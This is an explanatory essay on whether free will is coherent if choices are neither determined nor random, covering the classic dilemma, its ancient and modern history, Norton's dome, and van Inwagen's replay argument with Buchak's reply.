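# Is free will a coherent concept if a world is neither deterministic nor random?

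## The dilemma and the terms it uses

Free will is the control over their acts that people need to deserve praise or blame for them. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether people have it, and much of the argument concerns determinism, the idea that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Free will can seem to require that determinism be false, but there is an old argument that people would be no closer to having free will if it were.

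Alice has borrowed her brother's car and scraped the door. He rings to ask whether the car is all right. She could tell him the truth, but after a moment's thought she lies and says it is fine. Was the lie up to her?

1. Alice's act is determined or it is not.
2. If it is determined, the past fixed it before she was born.
3. If it is not determined, it is a matter of chance.
4. What the past fixed before she was born is not up to her, and neither is a matter of chance.
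5. So her act is not up to her, and since the same reasoning applies to anything anyone might do, no possible act is free.

The philosopher Peter Lipton put the argument in nearly this form in 2004. His statement is one of some thirty collected in Information Philosopher's *The Standard Argument Against Free Will*. The first four steps do not depend on cars or brothers, or on which laws of nature our world has, so the conclusion applies to every possible act. Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument is a well-known defence of the part about the past.

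Step 1 is a matter of logic, provided that "determined" always means that the state of the world at every earlier time, however remote, allowed nothing but the lie. Suppose that an undetermined event at breakfast put Alice in a bad temper and that everything afterwards followed necessarily from it. Then the lie was inevitable after breakfast, but not before she was born. It therefore counts as undetermined, so step 3 has to claim that an act is a matter of chance if chance played a part anywhere in the events leading to it. This is less obvious than the claim that a decision is a matter of chance if it stays open until the last moment.

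### Determinism, chance and control

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. If it is true, a full description of the world in 1850, together with the laws, implies that Alice will lie about the car. Indeterminism is the denial of determinism, so it requires only that at some time the state of the world and the laws allow more than one future. A single atom whose decay the past does not settle would make indeterminism true, even if Alice's lie still followed strictly from the laws and the state of the world on the day she was born.

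Objective chance is a probability that is a feature of the world and not a result of anyone's ignorance. An example is the probability that an atom will decay within an hour. Alice's brother might put the odds that she will lie at three in ten because he does not know what sort of day she has had, and better information would change his figure. If the chance is objective, it would still be three in ten given complete information about Alice, the car and everything else. Many statements of the dilemma use "random" where step 3 uses "a matter of chance". This causes trouble because "random" can also mean undetermined, done for no reason, or outside anyone's control.

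Control is whatever makes it the agent's doing that one thing happened and not another. If Alice had answered honestly and her brother had misheard her over a crackling line, he would have ended up with the same false belief, but it would not have been her doing. "Up to her" in step 4 means that she has control in this sense. The definition has to leave open what control consists in, because that is what the parties disagree about.

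Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political doctrine, is the view that free will exists and requires indeterminism. A libertarian thinks that people like Alice sometimes lie freely, but could not do so if the state of the world in 1850 had already determined that they would lie. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, though a compatibilist does not have to believe that it is true. On this view, Alice may have lied freely even if the past and the laws of nature allowed no other outcome.

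Determinism is different from predictability. In *Free Will*, Atle Ottesen Søvik (2022) notes that we may never be able to predict a determined future, since the information and calculation needed may be out of anyone's reach. Prediction can also succeed without determinism. Alice's mother may be right nine times in ten about when Alice will lie, even in a world full of chance. Søvik also cites experiments in which researchers used brain scans to predict people's choices several seconds ahead, with better accuracy than guessing. This accuracy is evidence only that earlier brain activity bears on the choice, whereas determinism would require that complete information make the prediction certain.

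Determinism is also different from fate, if fate means that a thing will happen whatever anyone does. Cicero's *De Fato* (*On Fate*), a dialogue set in 44 BCE, reports what was known as the idle argument: if it is your fate to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BCE and believed that every event has prior causes, replied that you may be fated to call the doctor as well as to recover. Similarly, if Milo will wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle with or without an opponent. If determinism is true, Alice's moment of thought helped cause her lie, and with different thoughts she might well have told the truth. If determinism threatens her freedom, it does so by raising the question of whether those thoughts were up to her.

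Fatalism can also start from logic. If it was already true in 1850 that Alice would lie, it can seem that she never had an alternative. Carneades, a sceptical philosopher of the second century BCE, answered that a prediction is true beforehand simply because things will turn out that way, just as a statement about the past is true because of what happened (Tim O'Keefe, *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this view, the truth of the prediction about Alice in 1850 did not cause anything.

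### Three things "there is no free will" can mean

People who are persuaded by the dilemma, or by half of it, draw different conclusions. Some, including hard determinists, conclude that free will does not exist, which is a claim about our world. Sofia Bonicalzi and Mario De Caro, introducing a collection of papers on free will in *Argumenta* (2025), define hard determinists as people who deny free will because they hold that causes determine every event, including human choices. A hard determinist needs only the half of the argument about the past, together with evidence that our world is deterministic, and can accept that people might be free in a world whose laws don't determine every event.

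Others conclude that free will could not exist. In Colin McGinn's 1995 statement of the dilemma, the outcome is that "freedom is not possible in any kind of possible world". On this view "free will" is like "the largest whole number", a phrase clear enough that one can prove nothing fits it.

Another conclusion is that the words "free will" have no clear sense, so nobody can answer whether Alice lied freely until someone explains what the question means. Calling free will incoherent can mean either this or that free will could not exist, and writers on the subject do not always make clear which they mean. Paul Russell, also in 1995, summed up the dilemma as showing that one cannot make "any coherent sense of moral freedom and responsibility", which could mean either.

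The difference affects what the dilemma can prove. Step 4 depends on a definite understanding of what it takes for an act to be up to someone. A person who thinks "up to someone" has no clear sense cannot offer the dilemma as a proof, because on that view step 4 is not clear enough to be true. So if the argument is sound, it shows that free will is impossible. An argument that the concept is unclear would instead have to show that people use the words in several ways or shift from one use to another as they argue.

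### How the argument took shape

Both halves of the dilemma appear in ancient philosophy, though mostly in the work of different philosophers. Epicurus (341–270 BCE) held that everything consists of atoms and the void they move in. According to Cicero, he feared that if weight always carried the atoms along by natural necessity, we would have no freedom, because the movement of atoms controls the movement of the mind. So he added a tiny sideways motion, the swerve, which happens at no fixed place or time.

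No surviving text by Epicurus mentions the swerve. One of the two fullest accounts of its role in freedom comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, in Book Two of *On the Nature of Things*. He starts from what he thinks anyone can see, that animals move as they please, and argues back to the swerve. When the starting gates open, racehorses take an instant to gather themselves before they surge forward, and Lucretius sees the delay as a sign that the motion begins inside them. If every motion followed from an earlier one in a fixed order, he asks, "whence comes this free will for living things all over the earth"? O'Keefe warns against reading too much into the translation. The Latin phrase, *libera voluntas*, refers to a power that Lucretius grants to every animal, and it has more to do with getting where one wants to go than with deserving blame.

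Scholars still dispute how the swerve was supposed to help. If swerves act directly on decisions, they could disrupt them, as in O'Keefe's example of a man who has decided to accept a job and is reaching for the telephone when a series of atomic swerves makes him sing "We Are the Champions". Cicero had already asked whether the atoms cast lots to settle which of them will swerve.

Cicero thought Carneades showed more insight in arguing that the Epicureans should have left out the atoms and maintained that the mind has a voluntary movement of its own. People who call such a movement uncaused mean only that no external, earlier cause produced it, just as people who call a jar empty mean that it has no wine or oil in it, not that it contains a vacuum. On this view, the cause of a voluntary movement is its own nature, which is to be in our power. The explanation is incomplete because it leaves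 open why Alice's mind moved towards the lie when it might have moved towards the truth.

Carneades also used the half of the dilemma about the past, but as an argument against fate. He argued that if everything has antecedent causes, then all events form a closely knit web, necessity brings everything about and nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate. He held that even Apollo could not have foretold that Oedipus would kill his father, because no earlier causes made it necessary. O'Keefe notes that Carneades was a sceptic who devised positions for the sake of argument and probably endorsed none of this.

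The other half of the dilemma, about what happens if the past does not fix the act, appears in recognisable form around 200 CE, in the dispute between the Stoics and Alexander of Aphrodisias, who held the chair of Aristotelian philosophy at Athens. The Stoic Chrysippus had compared a person to a roller on a slope, which needs a push to start but rolls because of its own shape. In the same way, he thought, our responses to what we perceive are ours even though something outside us sets them off. Alexander replied that a round thing on a slope has to roll, and that on this account a vicious person would have to do wrong. He wanted people to be able to do either of two things in exactly the same circumstances. He therefore had to meet the objection that if someone acts differently in the same circumstances, "motion without a cause is introduced". A short work that may also be Alexander's, excerpted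 in Richard Sorabji's sourcebook on the ancient commentators, contains the reply that the deliberation, the decision and the person cause the act, and that the person could have made a different choice from the same starting point.

Carlo Natali, in the same issue of *Argumenta*, writes that for centuries philosophers had to choose between universal necessity and a movement that springs from nothing. He thinks Aristotle had already found an alternative to both, with a notion of cause that does not always imply necessity. Historians dispute who first held a worked-out theory of free will that excludes determinism. Susanne Bobzien names Alexander, while O'Keefe names Carneades.

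In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume combined the two halves of the dilemma. He distinguished the liberty of spontaneity, which is the opposite of violence, from the liberty of indifference, which is "a negation of necessity and causes", and he identified the latter with chance. He called the doctrine of liberty absurd in one sense and "unintelligible in any other", thus charging it with both kinds of incoherence. Hume did not infer that nobody is free, since he thought the liberty of spontaneity was the only one worth preserving. In the later *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, he set out to show that the parties had disputed "merely for not understanding each other". By the 1870s, though, the American writer John Fiske was using both halves against the free-will doctrine, arguing that it fails if volitions have causes and that the result is absurd if they have none.

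Fiske and Hume both treated an act that nothing determines as an act without a cause. That was the common view of causation until the twentieth century, when, as Randolph Clarke and others have stressed, the idea of a cause that makes its effect likely without making it certain became popular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* traces the change. It matters for step 3 because a defender of the dilemma now needs an argument to get from "undetermined" to "uncaused". Alice's fear of her brother's temper, for example, may have caused her to lie even if, with the same fear, she might have told the truth.

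### Which step each reply denies

People who think an undetermined event may have no probability, an idea some physicists have taken up, deny step 3. Agent-causal libertarians also deny step 3. They hold that Alice as a whole person can cause her act without any earlier event determining that she does, and that an act caused this way is not left to chance. Other libertarians accept that the lie had an objective chance but deny the part of step 4 about chance, because they think an act can have an objective chance and still be the agent's doing. Compatibilists deny the part of step 4 about the past. Those who regard the question as a confusion reject the move to step 5 because they think "up to her" changes meaning during the argument. Mysterians, who think the nature of free will is beyond human understanding, can hold that one of the steps is false without claiming to know which.

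## Whether "determined" and "random" cover every possibility

Anyone who rejects step 3 has to hold that an act could be undetermined without being a matter of chance. Many writers think this makes no sense, because they take every event to be either determined or random. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued for this view in the journal *Mind* in 1961. In the abstract, reproduced on PhilArchive, he sets out to show that the libertarian view "cannot be consistently stated".

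Smart defined two views of the universe by what a superhuman calculator could predict, and Information Philosopher quotes both definitions. On the first view there is "unbroken causal continuity", meaning that it is possible in principle to measure a large enough region precisely enough, and to discover enough laws, for the calculator to predict any event in that region at a given time. On the second view "pure chance" reigns to some extent, so the calculator could not predict some events however much it knew about the universe at an earlier time. Smart said that believers in free will reject both views. They therefore need a theory that is neither deterministic nor indeterministic, which he argued is impossible.

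Smart's two definitions cover almost every possibility, since the second is close to a denial of the first. But this makes "pure chance" a very broad category. Suppose that nothing in the past settles whether Alice will lie about the car, and that she lies deliberately, using a power to lie or not. Her lie counts as pure chance under Smart's definition simply because the calculator could not have predicted it. The definition includes nothing about probability, reasons or control. A libertarian can therefore accept that there is pure chance in Smart's sense, because libertarians believe that the past does not settle some acts. They deny that these acts are pure chance in the everyday sense that nobody controls the outcome. Smart's argument shows that a theory cannot be neither deterministic nor indeterministic, but it doesn't show that a libertarian needs such a theory.

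The definition even covers some deterministic worlds, because a future can be inevitable and still impossible to calculate if nobody could discover the laws, even in principle.

The English philosopher A. J. Ayer had argued similarly in 1954. Either it is an accident that I choose as I do, he said, or it is not. If it is an accident, it is a matter of chance, and it would be irrational to hold me responsible. If it is not, there is presumably a causal explanation, which leads back to determinism. The argument seems to cover every possibility because "accident" can mean either an unintended event or an undetermined one. Alice scraped the car door by accident, but she did not lie by accident, since she meant to do it. It doesn't follow that the past determined the lie. If "accident" just means an undetermined event, then anything that is not an accident is determined, but we no longer have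 a reason to think that accidents excuse people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* traces Ayer's argument to the old assumption that an undetermined event has no cause.

*Yes, Free Will Exists*, an essay from Scientific American's former blog network, also claims that there is "no semantic space between determinism and randomness." It argues that if a choice is not fundamentally random, some disposition or necessity behind it must determine it. But a disposition, like a cause, need not determine its result. Alice's lie could reflect a tendency to lie when frightened even if she might have told the truth.

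The essay also calls a process random when nobody can find a pattern in it. In this sense an event can be both determined and random. Many computer programs, for example, generate "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting number. The sequence looks patternless, but anyone who knows the rule and the starting number can work it out. An undetermined process can also seem to have a pattern. If the tosses of a fair coin were undetermined, about one in every thousand sets of ten would still come up all heads. The essay grants that a random process can produce any pattern, and concludes that people who call a process random are only admitting that they do not know what lies behind it. If that is right, "random" describes someone's ignorance rather than the choice itself, so "determined" and "random" cannot be two kinds that together cover all choices.

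The physicist Arthur Eddington wrote in 1939 that there is "no half-way house between random and correlated behavior". Here "random" means unrelated to anything else, and there is a half-way house between that and being determined. Smoking, for example, makes lung cancer more likely but not certain. Eddington may have had a narrower point in mind, that quantum theory sets the odds of physical events and leaves the will no room to change them. That would be a claim about physics, which we could not establish from the meaning of "random".

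The argument that free will is logically impossible because it would have to be a third thing besides determinism and chance works only against people who define it that way, and few believers in free will do. Libertarians who regard human beings as wholly part of nature often accept a mixture of the two. Information Philosopher, for example, defends a two-stage account in which chance supplies possibilities and the person's character and values then select among them. In Alice's case, undetermined events in her brain might bring to mind lying, confessing and changing the subject, and her fears and values might then determine which she does. The whole process would involve only chance and determination, but it would be neither wholly random nor wholly determined.

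Some determinism may be useful in such a mixture. If Alice's decisions were so loosely connected to her speech that deciding to lie often led her to recite a poem, she would have little control over what she said. The connection need not be perfect, since people who sometimes misspeak still control most of what they say. Whether the mixture gives Alice enough control is harder to answer, because she did not choose which possibilities came to mind.

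### What "random" and "chance" can mean

In 2003, Laura Waddell Ekstrom accused Peter van Inwagen of equivocating on "chance", that is, of using the word in one sense in one part of his argument and in another sense in the next. He had argued that an undetermined act is a matter of chance, and that an agent can hardly have free will if the act is. Seth Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, sets out two of the senses Ekstrom distinguished. In one, an event is a chance event if its probability was less than 1, given earlier events and the laws of nature. In the other, it is a matter of chance if it happens "unpredictably, without intention or purpose".

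In the probability sense of "random", van Inwagen's first claim is plausible, but Ekstrom saw no reason to accept the second unless one has already decided that free will cannot involve alternatives that are really open. If "random" means having no purpose, the second claim is plausible but the first is false, because an act with undetermined causes can still be planned. Ekstrom concluded that no single sense of the word makes both claims true.

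The same test applies to the dilemma. Step 3 is true only if every undetermined act is random, and step 4 is true only if every random act is outside the agent's control.

| What "random" means | Is every undetermined act random in this sense? | Is every act that is random in this sense outside the agent's control? |
|---|---|---|
| Undetermined | Yes, by definition | Disputed |
| Governed by an objective chance | Only if no act is lawless | Disputed |
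| Unpredictable | Only in that nobody could be certain beforehand | No |
| Without intention or purpose | No | Not always |
| Outside anyone's control | Disputed | Yes, by definition |

The second row differs slightly from what Ekstrom allowed. A lawless event is an undetermined event to which the past and the laws give no probability, not even zero, so it does not have a probability of less than 1. If lawless acts are possible, an act could be undetermined without being a matter of chance in Ekstrom's first sense.

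Unpredictability is a poor reason to deny control. Alice's brother may have no idea what she will say when he rings, but she still decides what to say. A lack of intention is a better reason, since a twitch or a sneeze is not usually up to anyone. But Alice did not intend to scrape the door, and if she was looking at her phone, her brother could reasonably blame her. She could have paid attention, so the scrape was partly within her control.

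No row has an undisputed "yes" in both columns. The dilemma may still be sound, but it needs an argument that undetermined acts are outside the agent's control, because that doesn't follow from the definitions.

Shabo accepts this burden and thinks a defender of the dilemma can meet it without equivocating. He keeps to the probability sense throughout and compares human choices to a machine called the Randomizer, which uses quantum events to light either a red lamp or a white one, with equal probability. When Clara turns the key and the red lamp lights, turning the key may have been up to her, but which lamp lit was not. Shabo asks what makes an undetermined human choice different. It isn't enough that the choice comes from a person instead of a machine built to give random results, because a person can make a choice without its being up to them which choice they make.

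Shabo's claim is also weaker than step 5. He argues that no act with an objective probability below 1 is in fact an exercise of free will, but he leaves open whether one could be. Perhaps probability removes freedom only in combination with other facts about our world that could have been different. In that case, the comparison with the Randomizer could show that nobody has free will without showing that free will is impossible.

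### Three kinds of world

A world can fail to be deterministic in two ways, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Some of its fundamental laws may be probabilistic, or some of its events may not be covered by any law. *A New Role for Rollbacks*, a recent paper on van Inwagen's argument, makes the distinction exact. An indeterministic world is thoroughly probabilistic if, whenever its complete state at one time and the laws leave open what happens at a later time, they give each possibility an exact probability. If they sometimes do not, the world is partly lawless.

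Suppose Alice's brother rings at noon. In a deterministic world, the complete state of the world at 11:59 and the laws of nature together imply that she will lie. In a thoroughly probabilistic world, the same information might give a probability of 0.3 that she lies, 0.6 that she tells the truth and 0.1 that she does something else. In a partly lawless world, it might rule out her answering in a language she has never learned, but allow both the lie and the truth without giving either one any probability, not even 0.5.

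There are also cases in between, where the laws might imply only that the probability of a lie is somewhere from 0.2 to 0.5. Such a world counts as partly lawless, since a thoroughly probabilistic world must by definition have exact probabilities. Uncertainty that no single probability distribution describes is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has based a proposal about free will on it. The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen have also argued, in what they call the free will theorem, that some physical events are neither determined nor random.

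Lawless behaviour need not be erratic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a perfectly rational creature might be highly predictable even if no laws covered its behaviour. If someone offered Alice a painless cure for a painful illness, her brother could be confident that she would accept, whether or not any law of nature made it probable. More controversially, events in a lawless world might still have causes, if a particular person or event can cause something without a law connecting the two. Agent-causal libertarians have usually seemed committed to a world that is at least partly lawless.

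Calling an act "governed by" chance also assumes a view of what probabilities are. On the propensity view, the 0.3 probability that Alice lies is a tendency in the situation that helps to explain the outcome. On the frequency view, it only records how often such situations lead to a lie, so it depends partly on whether Alice herself lies. *A New Role for Rollbacks*, which argues that objective probabilities are incompatible with free will, relies on the propensity view and notes that the threat seems to vanish on the frequency view. A similar point applies to determinism. If laws of nature only describe regularities in what happens, including people's acts, it is less obvious that they impose anything on Alice.

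Whether "neither deterministic nor random" is a contradiction depends on what "random" means. If it means undetermined, the phrase contradicts itself, since it describes a world that is neither deterministic nor not deterministic. If it means governed by objective chance, the phrase is consistent, and a partly lawless world fits it. If it means without a reason, the phrase is consistent even in a thoroughly probabilistic world. Alice may have had a reason to lie, such as fear, and lied for that reason, even though the probability of the lie was only 0.3. If "random" means outside anyone's control, the phrase is consistent only if someone can control an undetermined act, which is the point in dispute.

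A world without laws of nature would be indeterministic, so the absence of laws does not avoid the contradiction in the first case. Someone might object that determinism perhaps takes for granted that there are laws, and is neither true nor false if there are none, just as "Has Alice stopped lying to her brother?" has no correct yes-or-no answer if she has never lied to him. But indeterminism is the denial of determinism, and without laws the state of the world at one time would not exclude any future except by logic.

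### A particle on top of a dome

Even Newton's mechanics, long the standard example of a deterministic theory, appears to allow lawless events. John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, described a simple case in 2003.

A particle sits at rest on the exact top of a frictionless dome. Let *r* be its distance from the top, measured along the surface. The dome has a special shape: at distance *r* the surface has dropped by (2/3*g*)*r*^(3/2), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The slope at that point is √*r*/*g*, and the part of gravity that pulls the particle along the surface is *g* times the slope, which is √*r*. Newton's second law then gives the particle's acceleration, written *r*″, in suitable units:

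*r*″ = √*r*

One solution is that the particle stays where it is, with *r* = 0 at all times. But there are others. Choose any time *T* and let the particle stay at the top until then, and afterwards let it move so that

*r* = (*t* − *T*)⁴/144

where *t* is the time. The speed is then (*t* − *T*)³/36 and the acceleration is (*t* − *T*)²/12. The square root of (*t* − *T*)⁴/144 is also (*t* − *T*)²/12, so the motion satisfies the equation. At time *T* the distance, speed and acceleration are all zero, and the two parts of the motion join smoothly. If distances are in metres and times in seconds, the particle is about 7 millimetres from the top one second after *T* and about 56 centimetres away after three seconds.

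The particle could therefore sit still for a minute or a thousand years and then slide off in any direction, or it could stay there forever. The laws allow all of these cases, and the particle's state is the same in each until it moves.

The motion is easier to understand in reverse. If someone pushes the particle up the side of the dome with exactly the right speed, it slows down, reaches the top and stops. Newton's laws allow any motion to run backwards, so they also allow a particle to rest at the top and then slide off. This argument fails for an ordinary round dome, where a particle with the right speed gets closer and closer to the top but never arrives, so the reversed motion never includes a period of rest. On Norton's dome, the force changes infinitely fast with distance at the top, so the standard theorem that guarantees a single solution to such equations does not apply there.

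Newton's laws also give no probability for the time *T*. Treating every moment as equally likely does not supply one, because the future has no end and equal shares of an infinite stretch of time cannot add up to 1. Radioactive decay avoids this problem because each kind of radioactive atom has a half-life, the time within which it has an even chance of decaying. The equation for the dome gives no length of time such a special role, since it stays the same when all times are stretched by some factor and all distances by the fourth power of that factor. Giving the particle a half-life would add a new law. If the particle moves, then, its motion is undetermined and has no objective chance, which makes it a lawless event.

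One objection is that the motion breaks Newton's first law, under which a body at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it. No force pushes the particle along the surface while it is at the top. Norton answers that the particle's acceleration matches the force on it at every instant. *T* is the last instant at which the particle is at rest, and there is no first instant at which it is moving. At any instant after *T*, it is already away from the top and a force is acting on it. A critic can insist that the first law means something stronger, that motion never begins without a cause. That would exclude the sliding particle, but only by adding a principle to the equation.

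Another objection is that no real surface could have the dome's shape, because the dome is infinitely curved at the very top and real surfaces consist of atoms. According to quantum mechanics, nothing could be perfectly still at an exact point either. If the top were rounded off even slightly, the only solution for a particle at rest there would be to stay there. Some critics conclude that such a surface does not belong in Newton's theory. Those who take the dome seriously can reply that the theory also uses point masses and frictionless surfaces, which do not exist either, and that banning a shape because it leads to indeterminism merely stipulates that the theory is deterministic. Which idealised systems count as Newtonian is still disputed.

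These objections give good reason to doubt that anything like Norton's particle exists. They do less to weaken the dome as a counterexample to the claim that everything must be either determined or a matter of objective chance. That claim is about every possible world, and the dome is a possibility that one can write down and check for contradictions.

But the particle does not have free will, since its sliding off is not up to it or to anyone else. Most people would call the slide random whether or not it had a probability. A defender of the dilemma could restate step 3 as the claim that an undetermined act is either governed by chance or lawless, and step 4 as the claim that neither kind is up to the agent. The defender would then need a reason to think that lawless acts are never up to anyone. Some libertarians might resist that claim, since Lara Buchak has suggested that they could require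 free acts to have no objective probability.

### "Non-chance indeterminism"

*Problem of Free Will in Determinism and Indeterminism* (*Philosophies*, May 2026) defends a further possibility. Under what it calls non-chance indeterminism, earlier physical conditions do not strictly determine an event, but the agent's reasons, character and higher-level organisation still shape it "in a principled way". The paper argues that van Inwagen and others exclude this possibility by assuming that whatever is not determined must be chance in a thin sense. On this thin conception, the physical state of the world and the laws fix a probability for each outcome, these probabilities take no account of anyone's reasons or character, and there is nothing more to add about why one outcome happened.

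The paper's illustration comes from Robert Kane, a libertarian philosopher who held that people partly form their own characters through certain difficult choices. In such a choice, a person struggles between two motives, and undetermined processes in the brain affect which one the person acts on. If Alice is torn between honesty and keeping the peace, she acts for a reason of her own whether she tells the truth or lies. This is a good answer to the claim that an undetermined act must be done for no reason. But Alice had both motives all along, so although her wish to keep the peace explains why she lied, it doesn't obviously explain why she lied rather than told the truth.

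The paper also uses a thought experiment to argue that a single undetermined quantum event can affect what a person does. An atom in a small transparent vessel is about to emit a photon, a particle of light, in a random direction. Someone sitting nearby in the dark has been told to press a button if they see a flash. The probability that the photon enters the pupil is about *A*/4π*d*², where *A* is the pupil's area and *d* is its distance from the atom. For a pupil 7 millimetres wide at a distance of one metre, this is about three in a million. Experiments suggest that people can detect single photons better than chance. Whether the person presses the button would therefore depend on an event that, on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing in the past determined.

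The example counts against the idea that quantum chance always averages out before it can affect human behaviour. But as the paper acknowledges, it is not a case of indeterminism without chance, because whether the photon arrives is not up to the person with the button.

The paper then considers models that treat the mind as a computer and models that describe it with equations for how its state changes over time. Both kinds allow only strict rules and noise with fixed probabilities. The paper concludes that such models cannot show that non-chance indeterminism is impossible, since they have no way to represent it. This conclusion is fair, but it does not help to show that such indeterminism is possible. The paper says it offers no positive theory of free will, and it concludes overall that present science neither establishes free will nor rules it out.

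The paper also mentions Christian List, who argues that people can have alternatives at the level of agents even if physics is deterministic. If we describe Alice as someone who fears her brother's temper and values honesty, that description is compatible with her lying and with her telling the truth. A complete description of every particle in her body and surroundings might be compatible with only one of these. List thinks the first description is the relevant one when we ask what Alice can do. On his view, an act can be determined at the level of physics and open at the level of agents. This is not an exception to step 1, because step 1 concerns the complete state of the world.

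So it remains unclear what non-chance indeterminism is. Suppose that Alice's fear raises the probability that she will lie from 0.2 to 0.6. Her reasons then shape what she does without determining it, as the paper's description requires. But if her fear is part of the complete state of the world, that state and the laws give the lie a probability of 0.6, and the lie is an ordinary event with an objective chance. It differs from thin chance only because her reasons help set that chance. If the complete state and the laws instead assign no probability to the lie, it is a lawless event, and her reasons must shape it without making it more or less likely. The paper does not explain how they could do so.

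## Replaying a choice: does an undetermined act have to be a matter of chance?

A lawless act would be an exception to step 3 of the dilemma, because it would be undetermined without having an objective chance. Peter van Inwagen's replay argument, in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000), allows no such exceptions. It starts from the assumption that a choice is undetermined and concludes that the choice had an objective chance and was therefore not free. Van Inwagen uses "free will" to mean the ability to do more than one thing. In *Metaphysics* (2009), van Inwagen compares making a decision to coming to a fork in the road, and writes that people with free will are "at least sometimes able to take more than one of the forks".

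His example is also a woman called Alice who is deciding whether to lie, so we can reuse the lie about the car. Suppose that nothing determined it. Right after Alice tells her brother that the car is fine, God returns the universe to its state one minute earlier and lets events go forward again. Alice has the same fears and values as before, and no memory of having answered. The past and the laws leave her answer open, so this time she may tell the truth. God replays the minute again and again while we watch from outside.

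Buchak's *Free Acts and Chance* (2013) gives an example in which Alice lies 35 times in the first 100 replays, 326 times in the first 1,000 and 3,076 times in the first 10,000. The share of lies seems to be settling near 0.3, so we would say that she has a 30 per cent chance of lying in the next replay. Since every replay starts from exactly the same state as the original occasion, she must have had a 30 per cent chance of lying then too, and her lie was like the toss of a coin that lands heads three times in ten. In van Inwagen's own version, the two answers come up about equally often, and anyone who has watched 726 replays has the "inescapable impression" that the 727th will be due to chance. He adds that the conclusion holds whether or not God actually carries out any replays, since they could not change what happened the first time.

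Buchak divides the argument into three premises:

- P1. If Alice's choice is undetermined and God replays it many times, then as the replays go on it becomes more and more likely that the share of lies will settle at some definite number.
- P2. If the share would settle at a definite number, then Alice's lie had an objective chance equal to that number before she answered.
- P3. If an act has a definite objective chance beforehand, it is not free.

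P1 and P2 imply that every undetermined choice has a definite objective chance, and P3 adds that no such choice is free.

As Shabo explains, van Inwagen is convinced that free will is incompatible with determinism and that there is an intractable problem about how an undetermined act could be free. But his deepest conviction is that free will exists. He therefore believes that the case against free will contains a mistake, though he cannot find it, and so he says that free will "remains a mystery".

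Christopher Evan Franklin objects that the story is impossible because a single world cannot have two different futures. If God really rolled back time, he argues, Alice would always make the same decision. Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020), in *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument*, answer that God could instead wait until Alice has answered, erase her memory of answering and put the particles back where they were. Repeating this would give a long series of choices that start from the same state, which is enough for the argument.

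### Does the share of lies have to settle?

Buchak objects to P1. She takes van Inwagen's claim that the share will "almost certainly" settle to rely on the law of large numbers. Under this law, if independent trials all have the same probability *p* of a certain result, the share of trials with that result becomes more and more likely to be close to *p* as the number of trials grows. This is why a coin with a 0.3 chance of landing heads will almost certainly land heads in about 30 per cent of a long series of tosses.

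But the law applies only to trials that have a probability. Van Inwagen's argument is circular because he can use the law for Alice's replays only if her lie already has an objective chance, which is what P1 and P2 are supposed to establish.

Buchak illustrates what could happen if Alice's act had no objective probability with a series of replays in which the share of truthful ones never settles. Alice lies in the first replay, tells the truth in the next 9, lies in the next 90, tells the truth in the next 900, and so on.

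| Replays so far | Lies so far | Share of lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 91 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.091 |
| 10,000 | 9,091 | 0.9091 |
| 100,000 | 9,091 | 0.0909 |

Each run of identical answers is nine times as long as everything before it, so the share of each answer swings forever between about 1/11 and 10/11.

Buchak's argument requires only that Alice produce this series, not that she follow its pattern on purpose, which she could not do because she remembers nothing from one replay to the next. A series this neat would be extremely improbable if each replay had the same chance of a lie. But if the lie is a lawless event, the past and the laws assign no probability to it or to a series of such lies, so van Inwagen has no basis for calling any series unlikely.

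We couldn't find out whether the share settles by watching the replays, either. Even if it were 0.3076 after 10,000 replays, Alice could lie in each of the next 90,000, which would raise it to about 0.93. Buchak concludes that P1 is an empirical claim that nobody could test, even in principle. She accepts P2 because an objective chance would be the best explanation if the share did settle.

### Free acts without chances

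Buchak calls people who accept P3, that an act with a definite objective chance is not free, "chance-incompatibilists". Van Inwagen's argument seems to force them to give up either belief in free will or P3. But if P1 is unsupported, they can say that free acts have no objective chance until the agent performs them. On this view, Alice's lie was a lawless event that she controlled. Buchak suggests that this view would give agent-causal libertarians a definite way to distinguish the events that people cause from other events, though other libertarians could adopt it too.

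Buchak argues that an undetermined act could lack a probability without conflicting with physics, even though quantum mechanics gives probabilities for so many events. The argument uses a point from the philosopher Alan Hájek. Physicists calculate quantum probabilities with the Born rule, which gives the probability of a result if a particular measurement takes place. The rule might give a probability of 0.5 that the result will be "up" if a physicist measures a certain electron, but it does not give a probability that the physicist will make the measurement. Hájek argues that quantum mechanics could not supply one even in principle. He compares the feeling that every event must have a chance to the feeling that a particle must always have a definite position and momentum, which physicists have questioned since Niels Bohr's time.

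Buchak grants that Hájek's argument is controversial. Even if it is right, it shows only that quantum mechanics does not require free acts to have chances, which is no reason to believe that they lack them.

It also leaves a question about conditional chances. Suppose an atom near Alice has an even chance of decaying before her brother rings. If she had a 0.4 chance of lying given that it decays, and a 0.2 chance given that it does not, then her overall chance of lying would be

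(0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.3.

If her lie has no overall chance, at least one of the two conditional chances must be missing too. The same is true when we condition on any other event that has a definite chance. Buchak thinks this is all a chance-incompatibilist needs.

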